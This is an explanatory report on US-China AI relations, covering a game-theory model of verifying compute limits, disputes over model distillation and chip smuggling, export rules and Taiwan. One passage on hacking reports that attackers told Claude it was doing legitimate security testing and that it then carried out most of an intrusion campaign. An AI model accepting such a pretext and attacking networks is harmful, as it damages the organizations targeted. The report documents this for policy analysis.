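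Governments also can't be sure what a rival would do after winning the AI race. A country with far more powerful AI than anyone else could promise to respect other countries, but it would also have the power to break that promise later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers ways to make such promises believable, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behavior, and countries still lack reliable ways to show each other that their systems have an agreed property. A rival therefore has good reason to fear coming second even if the leader means well.

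Talks can ease a security dilemma caused by misunderstanding, but they help much less with a commitment problem, which remains even when both governments understand each other perfectly.

### A worked example

In this example, two states agree to a limit on AI, such as a cap on the compute for any one training run. The invented numbers in the table show how much each outcome is worth to each state.

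| Outcome | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| A cheats and B does not find out in time | 4 | 0 |
| A cheats, B finds out in time, and both race | 1 | 1 |

If B cheats instead, the payoffs are reversed. State A must choose without knowing what B will do. Let p be the chance that a state detects the other's cheating in time to respond, and q be A's estimate of the chance that B complies.

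If governments A and B both comply, A gets 3. If A complies and B cheats, A gets 1 when it finds out in time and 0 when it doesn't. A's expected payoff from complying is 3q + p(1 − q), where q is the probability that B complies and p is the probability that A finds out in time if B cheats.

If A cheats while B complies, A gets 1 if B finds out and 4 if B doesn't, which averages 4 − 3p, where p is the chance that B finds out. If both cheat, they are racing, and A gets 1. If q is the chance that B complies, A's expected payoff from cheating is q(4 − 3p) + (1 − q).

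Complying pays only if the first expression is at least as large as the second. That condition simplifies to p + 2pq ≥ 1, or:

q ≥ (1 − p) / (2p)

With p = 0.4, A must be 75% confident that B will comply. With p = 0.6 it needs about 33% confidence, and with p = 0.9 only about 6%. Below p = 1/3, the required confidence exceeds 100%. A would then do better by cheating even if it were certain that B would comply, because it would probably get away with it.

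Trust and verification can partly replace each other. Two governments that deeply distrust each other could keep a deal if they could monitor each other very well. But trust cannot make up for very weak monitoring, and a state that is sure its rival will cheat should race unless it is certain to detect the cheating.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI more fully. Its payoffs differ from those above but have the same order. In its main example, a detection chance of about 32% is enough to deter a country from cheating if it expects its rival to comply. That is close to the one-third in the illustration only because the assumed payoffs are similar. Neither figure is an estimate of what a real agreement would need.

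In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that mainly fears catastrophe might want much better odds, which would require more monitoring. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating, and in Gan's example, doubling the cost of monitoring makes a deal impossible from the start.

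Detection must also come early enough to be useful, and the time available for it shrinks as a pause continues. Both countries keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the start of the pause Gan models, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After a year of compliance it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would therefore work at first but be too slow a year later. With the payoffs and monitoring costs held fixed, the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

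### What the example leaves out

The illustration covers a single decision, but the United States and China deal with each other year after year. A state that cheats gains one point immediately, but if the other state finds out and stops cooperating, the cheater loses two points in every later round. Repeated dealings can therefore support compliance that a single round would not. This helps less if one secret advance could settle the contest for good, because the winner would not need later cooperation. *The Tragedy of Productivity* treats lasting cooperation on AI as a hypothesis rather than a result.

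The two states in the example also start as equals. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) cites an estimate that China has only one-seventh of America's computing power. A limit that froze both countries in place would leave China second, so complying might be worth 2 to China rather than 3. Deterring China from cheating would then require at least a two-thirds chance of detection, up from one-third. Inspections good enough to deter the United States might therefore not deter China.

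A stronger China would have less reason to reject a freeze, but Washington would find it harder to deter China from breaking one. Gan calculates that if the country six months behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The example also leaves out private companies, which train most frontier models. A government could comply sincerely while one of its companies secretly exceeded the limit. The other government might not be able to tell whether the company or the government was responsible, or might not care.

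Companies and their staff can also push for restraint. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) proposed three steps toward slower development: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic, which Amodei leads, committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Outside evaluators could make an American company's conduct easier to check, but they would provide no information about Chinese companies.

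### The case against accepting limits

American opponents of a slowdown mostly argue that the United States must keep its lead. On 13 September 2026 Trump said he did not want to give up America's edge over China and that winning would help address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The same day House Speaker Mike Johnson called losing that edge a "national security threat", according to Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

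Some people who want slower AI development share the fear of falling behind China. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). In May, Anthropic argued that democracies already hold a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit commercially from policies that hold them back.

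Another American argument against limits is that they slow the more open side. Reporters, courts and former employees can expose an American company that breaks a promise, while a Chinese violation might stay hidden. Suppose China would detect American cheating 90% of the time, but the United States would detect Chinese cheating only 30% of the time. If a 30% chance of being caught is too low to deter cheating, China would gain by cheating even if it fully trusted the United States. The United States could predict this and would have no reason to comply, so the deal would fail despite American openness.

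This is a serious argument against unverified limits but a weak one against talks, which do not require either country to slow down. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials say AI safety talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can also use talks to learn about the US. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* reports that American officials allege China sends spies to unofficial meetings.

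It is also debatable which country is more open. Castillo and Chan note that Xi has presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI, and *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, criticizes leading American developers for moving toward secrecy. But publishing a finished model does not reveal what else its developer is training, and a limit on training runs would depend on that information.

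China's main objection is that a limit would preserve America's advantage. China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and it worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Xin Qiang of Fudan University in Shanghai told the Global Times in September that AI governance should not become a tool to "lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told the same newspaper that the United States would not constrain China's progress.

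American proposals give Beijing some grounds for this suspicion. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to frontier compute. In the example's terms, Amodei's combination holds down China's payoff from complying, so monitoring must meet a higher standard. China's position may be softening, though. An adviser to the Chinese government said Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese developers have released many impressive models since April.

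### The case for cooperating

Supporters of cooperation argue that accidents and misuse would hurt both countries. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the two presidents should not risk losing control of AI in a race to dominate it, and that an agreement could fit in a "one-page document". Xi said at the Washington summit that AI should always remain "under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Xue Lan, who heads a Chinese state expert committee on AI, told state media that models should not be able to improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

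AI misuse gives the two governments a reason to cooperate even without much trust. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told Congress that AI is as much a proliferation problem as a contest between great powers, and that winning the race is "necessary but not sufficient". In an interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass (Hass and Chan), Kyle Chan said that fighting misuse does not require "broad trust" or a compromise on national interests. He proposed common, nonbinding safety guidelines so that criminals could not switch to whichever country's models were less restricted. He did not expect either government to accept binding limits on its military capabilities.

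Like RAND, Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), thinks shared danger gives the rivals a reason to cooperate. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), he cites past cooperation on the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation as precedents.

In the worked example, though, both states would rather both comply than both race, but without good monitoring they still race. Evidence that a race endangers everyone is therefore not enough to prevent one. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University thought concrete bilateral steps unlikely and said that progress might need "some accident or crisis".

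### Is AI a race with one winner?

Whether a government accepts a limit depends heavily on what it expects to happen to the winner of the AI race. Trump's view is that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this outlook by measuring a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses to work on safety then loses security whenever its rival continues, so both cut safety to the minimum. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint. The result follows from the assumption that governments value relative capability over safety, and the security formula has no term for an accident that harms the winner.

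*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modeled as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does and to race if the other races. Both mutual cooperation and a mutual race can therefore be stable. Suppose that, in the example, an undetected cheater risks losing control of its own system, so that cheating is worth 2 rather than 4. Complying is then the better choice for a government that is 50% confident the other side will comply, even with no monitoring. Fear of AI can partly substitute for verification, but only if governments believe that the winner would be in danger too. Trump has implied the opposite by claiming that winning would help address the risks.

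Other critics doubt that the first country to reach advanced AI would gain a lasting advantage. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Bauschard also asks why a small lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Gan's model offers one reason for doubt. In it, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. The follower's temporary lead would be decisive only if the follower could use it while ahead, for example in a cyberattack.

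Belief in a decisive lead can be dangerous even if it is wrong. The Cairo Review's essay calls the AI arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. As developers approach human-level AI, neither government will know exactly how close the other is to it, and one that thinks it is losing might attack its rival's data centers. The essay identifies this kind of misunderstanding as the primary risk around AI development.

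The word "race" fits how Washington describes itself better than it fits Beijing's policies. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, reports that after the September summit Trump still intended to outpace China in developing advanced AI. Lee describes the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the Chinese debate as one between control and speed. An essay that month by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, began with the danger that hostile forces would use AI to spread rumors and stir up unrest. Chen called for stronger Communist Party leadership and closer monitoring of risks rather than slower development.

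China's "AI+" program is mainly about adoption, with targets of more than 70% for AI agents and similar products by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, Kulacki (2025) cites a December 2025 account from one unnamed Chinese expert, who said that the idea of artificial general intelligence does not drive Party policy and that Chinese companies focus more on robotics and other products with immediate uses. The same expert acknowledged that China's largest AI companies pursue general intelligence, and *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes Chinese labs as no less focused on superintelligence than American ones. China's armed forces also made the use of AI in warfare a formal objective in 2019.

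If Beijing mainly wants to use AI in factories and public services, it might give up less by limiting the largest training runs than people who expect the AI race to have a single winner would assume. But American officials would still have to guess at Beijing's intentions, and they would worry about a Chinese lab trying to build superintelligence whether or not the Party had made that a priority.

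## What does each government hold against the other?

Officials in Washington and Beijing judge each other's intentions partly by past conduct, and both have long lists of complaints. American officials mostly object to what Chinese hackers, buyers and AI companies have allegedly taken, while Chinese officials mostly object to what the United States withholds, above all advanced chips. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, calls the result a "trust deficit". Xiao argues that the two governments agree on many of the dangers of AI, but that each first asks whether any proposal would help the other.

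### Hacking

The two countries have accused each other of hacking for many years, and continued to do so after a 2015 agreement against commercial cyber theft. In February 2024, American security agencies warned that a Chinese state-backed group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of energy, water, transport and communications operators. They judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis. A Chinese government cybersecurity center replied that the United States had made the story up.

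Hackers now use AI models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. The company was highly confident that the group worked for the Chinese state. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing, and Anthropic estimated that Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation with little human help. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that did not work. Anthropic drew these conclusions from its own records, and outsiders could not check who the attackers were. Beijing denies sponsoring such attacks.

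China has likewise accused the American National Security Agency (NSA) of cyberattacks on the center that keeps China's standard time and on Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and defense research. Here too, most of the evidence comes from the accuser.

### Copying models

A newer American complaint concerns distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They object when competitors distill their models, because their terms of use forbid it and the competitor saves much of the cost of research.

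Just Security, an American law and policy forum, traces the suspicions to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others in a memo to a House of Representatives committee. Mahmood, who cited the memo in testimony to the same committee in April 2026, called Chinese methods of acquiring American AI "inherently escalatory" because, taken to the extreme, they would draw in China's security services.

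The US government then took up the companies' complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House memo from April. Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's most powerful model, Claude Fable 5. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies thought the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", as quoted in ABC News' *China hits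 back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). That is a weaker claim than that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

China's foreign ministry called the charges unfounded and credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". The commerce ministry gave a more substantive reply. Its spokesperson, quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report in the state-run Global Times, called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Chen and Li also complain that the advisory contained no evidence. In July, days after Kratsios spoke, the ministry had already accused many American companies of training their models on Chinese ones (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

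The charge of a double standard is partly fair, since the technique is the same whoever uses it. But Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, often under licenses that let others build on them. Anthropic forbids competitors from training on Claude's outputs and does not offer Claude in China. If its figures are right, the Chinese companies used false accounts to get around both restrictions.

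American officials disagree about how much the copying matters. The September advisory linked it to Chinese military and cyberattack capabilities and warned that it was helping Chinese models catch up. Kratsios had argued in April that the abilities of copied models might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation. Bessent said on the day of the advisory that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

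### Smuggled chips and the Nvidia affair

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but some get there anyway. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chip designer, Nvidia, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

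The senators were mainly interested in Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to a joint government statement in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and Singapore police inspected the company's sites, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

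Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed smuggled chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof, according to *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Korea Times. American investigators had Nvidia's records and help from the Singapore police, but the question was still open two years later. They would have neither advantage if they had to count chips inside China.

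The case became a spy scandal in November because of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies that she was a spy, and Jensen Huang told senators he did not believe she was. He resigned on 12 November, a week before the Shenzhen summit, and Nvidia has since reinstated him. Officials said Trump would not raise the matter with Xi. Ker Gibbs, a former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Shanghai, told Politico that "this scandal will be in the room even if semiconductors aren't discussed" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*).

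Some of the anger in Washington is directed at the US government itself. Senator Elizabeth Warren told the hearing that one of the main questions was why "our government let him do that", meaning let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

China's government says little about individual smuggling cases. On 12 November a reporter asked the foreign ministry about reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University had bought several of Nvidia's H200 chips despite the controls. Spokesperson Mao Ning said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and objected instead to American "discriminatory lists", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

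### Companies and the military

American officials worry about chips and copied models partly because they do not regard Chinese AI companies as independent of the state. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages the armed forces to draw on commercial technology, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to its Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive American technology, saying the company was helping to modernize the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. In June 2025 an unnamed senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations, but offered little public evidence.

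Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told Chen and Li that Washington forcibly links ordinary corporate work to the military to justify more sanctions. American AI companies do military work too. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Since commercial AI has military uses in both countries, the stronger American complaint is that a Chinese company could not refuse to work with its country's military.

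### What Beijing objects to

The Chinese government's central complaint is that the United States uses national security as an excuse to hold back China's economy. Washington has tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chip-making tools several times since October 2022. China's commerce ministry answers each step in much the same words. In June 2026, for example, it accused the United States of having "repeatedly abused export controls", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). Beijing also suspects that some of the American chips it can buy contain backdoors.

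American officials reply that they restrict only sensitive technology. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, said in November that it wanted the world to adopt American technology "for legitimate commercial purposes". But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an American law firm's guide for its clients, describes the controls as meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier models, whether for military or civilian purposes. This supports part of the Chinese complaint, because a rule that keeps a frontier model from the army also keeps it from hospitals that could use it.

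Washington also restricts Chinese AI at home. On 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security published a notice banning DeepSeek from federal agencies under an order from late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) connects the ban to the distillation dispute. China's commerce ministry understood the order to cover civilian agencies' use of any Chinese company's AI. It replied that China gives equal weight to development and security and that Chinese companies provide safe and reliable services (China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

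These restrictions make Chinese officials suspicious of AI safety talks. Xiao writes that people in China widely believe there is "a strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of security. American officials have done little to discourage this belief. In September, less than two weeks before leading the AI talks in New York, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". But nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would slow Chinese AI development, so the fear is about what Washington might ask for later.

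The last Chinese complaint is that the United States rejects global rules. Washington declined to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, and that September Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. Xiao adds that some countries write AI rules within their alliances and leave China out. American officials do not deny the substance of this complaint, but defend the policy as a way to protect innovation and national sovereignty.

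### The chip rules as of December 2026

AsiaOne reported that Bessent said on 20 November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under license. Trump had agreed to such sales in December 2025. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, which China is not allowed to buy. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he said was "probably many years behind".

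Chinese companies could also rent American compute from data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell its chips more freely. The chips never entered China, so the controls on physical exports did not clearly apply. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule intended to close this gap. The table combines this rule with the older restrictions.

| Transaction | Rule in early December 2026 |
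|---|---|
| Selling chips more advanced than the H200 to China | Not allowed |
| Selling the H200 to China | Allowed with a license |
| Supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere that rents a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Requires a license |
| Continuing to rent out such compute under arrangements that predate the rule | Requires a license by mid-February 2027 |
| Selling advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Requires a license, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States |

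The third restriction covers the chips rather than the rental contract. A seller needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide compute above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. The restriction also applies to a data center that bought its chips for other customers and later decides to serve Chinese ones.

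The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Several sites that pool their computing count as one. A Chinese startup can therefore still rent a moderate amount of American compute abroad, but not the many thousands of chips that a frontier training run usually takes.

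Commerce singled out the five countries because it considers them likely routes for diverting chips to China. The rule also formally abolished most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025, including a control on exporting the weights of some models.

Congress may tighten export controls further. The House has passed a bill that would extend them to remote access by law, so that a later administration could not simply withdraw them. Senators have proposed tracking AI chips after sale, letting Congress review licenses for China, and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chip-making tools.

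### Why the date of the rule matters

The Commerce Department released the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. The Associated Press reported that the rule took effect immediately, but Morrison Foerster says it took effect on 19 November, the day of the meeting.

China objected within a day. Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said it departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, noted how close in time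 the threat was to the summit. Neither Guo nor the ministry said which understanding the rule had broken, and the September texts on AI do not mention chips.

American politics probably explain the timing of the new chip restrictions better than diplomacy does. Huang had resigned four days earlier, and the administration expected hard questions from Congress about chips reaching China. Still, the people responsible for the summit must have accepted the risk. BIS announced, unusually, that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent, who leads the AI Dialogue for the United States, also runs the Treasury.

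The sentence may also reflect a quarrel inside the administration. Bessent had said the previous week that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. If Trump's guess is right, the wish for good relations had already weakened enforcement of export controls, which is what American opponents of cooperation fear.

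### Can controls and cooperation coexist?

These grievances did not prevent talks and declarations through 2026. The White House issued its memo on copied models in April, and the two presidents agreed in May to start an AI dialogue. The September advisory came out 12 days before the talks in New York. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi still reached their understanding on military AI after the chip rule. Beijing protested loudly against each US action but did not break off talks.

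But those steps require little from either government. The incident channel, which requires more, was still unfinished at the last report. It is not known whether the chip rule has delayed it.

Some people want to keep chip rules out of the AI talks altogether. Amodei's proposal to coordinate on safety while keeping export controls depends on this separation, and Bessent relied on it when he said that competition had nothing to do with keeping humans involved in military operations. The strongest reason for the separation is that if Washington were willing to trade chips for safety commitments, Beijing would have an incentive to withhold cooperation on accidents until it got chips, and American opponents of chip sales would have an incentive to block the talks. From the Chinese side, Xiao supports a version of the same idea in *Beyond the AI Race*. Xiao wants to "decouple the governance of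 risks from the competition over capabilities", but admits that this is not easy.

Cooperation is especially hard when the same US officials handle both AI safety and export controls. A Chinese delegation that comes to discuss testing models will face the people who are limiting the compute available to Chinese developers.

Those who think the controls damage cooperation believe the separation cannot last. Xiao argues that in a race each side sees even the other's precautions as hostile, and that officials who propose cooperation risk appearing to concede an advantage. Controls can also affect safety work directly. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and that British officials feared companies were falling into line with American protectionism. They add that the US government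 had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Chen and Li were writing in a Chinese state newspaper, which has an obvious interest in this story. But if a close American ally has trouble getting a model for testing, China is unlikely to get one.

Export controls on chips have not stopped the two governments from talking, and there is no sign that they would stop either from warning the other of an accident. But they would complicate an agreement to limit training runs, because that limit would concern compute, which the controls ration. Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to a cap on compute without discussing who may buy chips.

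### The Chinese case for cooperating on shared risk

Chinese scholars offer a way to cooperate despite the distrust. Xiao begins by contrasting the Western tradition of security policy, in which governments build trust gradually through rules and transparency, with Chinese diplomacy, in which trust is more often a condition for starting cooperation. American officials can therefore see a proposal for inspections as a way to create trust, while Chinese officials see it as a demand for secrets made by a country they do not trust.

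Xiao considers "strategic mutual trust" unrealistic at present, so there would be no cooperation on AI if China kept strictly to its own tradition. But AI spreads quickly and behaves unpredictably, and a failure in one country can harm the other. Xiao concludes that the two governments should instead base cooperation on a shared understanding of risk. They could then take narrow steps, such as exchanging information about accidents and agreeing on basic safety principles for high-risk uses, without having to accept each other's values or stop competing.

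Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua University, makes a similar case in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) and wants the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" rather than only as technological competitors. Sun recommends starting with non-military subjects, because nuclear weapons and other strategic systems are too sensitive for much openness and would raise verification problems. On military AI, Sun would build on the principle of human control over nuclear weapons rather than rush into detailed talks. Camp and Bachman, who see the most difficulty in commercial AI, recommended that Washington do the reverse and talk about military AI while leaving commercial AI alone.

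The argument from shared risk is convincing for the modest steps that Xiao and Sun propose, and most of what the two governments agreed in September resembles them. It does not extend to binding limits, which would also need verification. The older grievances will hinder even the exchange of information about accidents. Suppose an AI agent from one country enters a power company's network in the other. If the agent is a malfunctioning commercial product, its government can easily say so. If an intelligence service was operating it, that government would have to confess to spying, lie, or stay silent, and the other country's officials know this before any call takes place.

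## How does the dispute over Taiwan affect AI cooperation?

The dispute over Taiwan has not stopped the United States and China from talking about AI. But it has twice led Beijing to break off talks about military risks, and it is the most likely cause of a war that would end AI cooperation.

Beijing claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people, as part of China and has not ruled out taking it by force. The People's Republic has never governed the island, where the losing side in the Chinese Civil War set up its government in 1949. The United States recognizes the People's Republic as China's only legal government but merely "acknowledges" Beijing's position on Taiwan. American law commits Washington to supplying Taiwan with defensive arms, and American presidents have usually left open whether they would fight for it. President Lai Ching-te's government in Taipei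 says that Taiwan is already a sovereign country and so has no need to declare independence, and that only its people may decide its future.

### When Beijing suspends talks

Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Two days after she left, China canceled or suspended eight kinds of contact with the United States, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). They included all three regular channels between the two militaries, as well as cooperation on migration, crime, drugs and climate change. The table shows when the best documented of them restarted.

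| Channel | First contact afterward | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali, November 2022 | 3 months |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Washington, January 2024 | 17 months |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | New working group in Beijing, January 2024 | 18 months |
| Military maritime safety meetings | Hawaii, April 2024 | 20 months |
| Talks between regional commanders | Video call, September 2024 | 25 months |

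Two of the three military channels took longer to recover than anything else in the table. At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore military talks and to start AI talks. Before that, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs that day, and Beijing declined. The planned channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way, since a government that is angry enough may not answer.

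The second suspension was of nuclear arms control talks. American and Chinese officials had held a rare round on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said Beijing would "hold off" on another round because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan (Liang, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, 2024). The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" (DW, *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales*, 2024).

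Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, points to Lin's full explanation and to the disappointing results of earlier official and unofficial talks. If China was getting little from the negotiation, it may have found the arms sales a convenient reason to leave.

There is no known public announcement that these consultations have resumed. Trump did claim to have discussed arms control in Beijing in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, talked for more than an hour about subjects that included nuclear arms (BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026)), but a conversation of that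 length can't replace work by specialists.

Beijing did not suspend the AI talks in 2024. A month after Lin's announcement, the two governments agreed to arrange a second round, and in November Biden and Xi issued their Lima statement on nuclear decisions while the nuclear consultations were still suspended. Disputes over Taiwan evidently disrupt a series of expert meetings more easily than a single statement by the two presidents.

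Neither suspension affected trade negotiations. This supports the otherwise odd decision to put the AI Dialogue under the officials who negotiate tariffs, because Beijing has more to lose by walking out on them. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication lacks this protection. It closely resembles what Beijing canceled in 2022, and it would matter more than any other agreement if an AI-guided weapon went astray.

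### What depends on Taiwan's chips?

Both countries' AI industries depend on factories in Taiwan, though America's depends on them much more. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the leading AI chips that American companies design, including Nvidia's.

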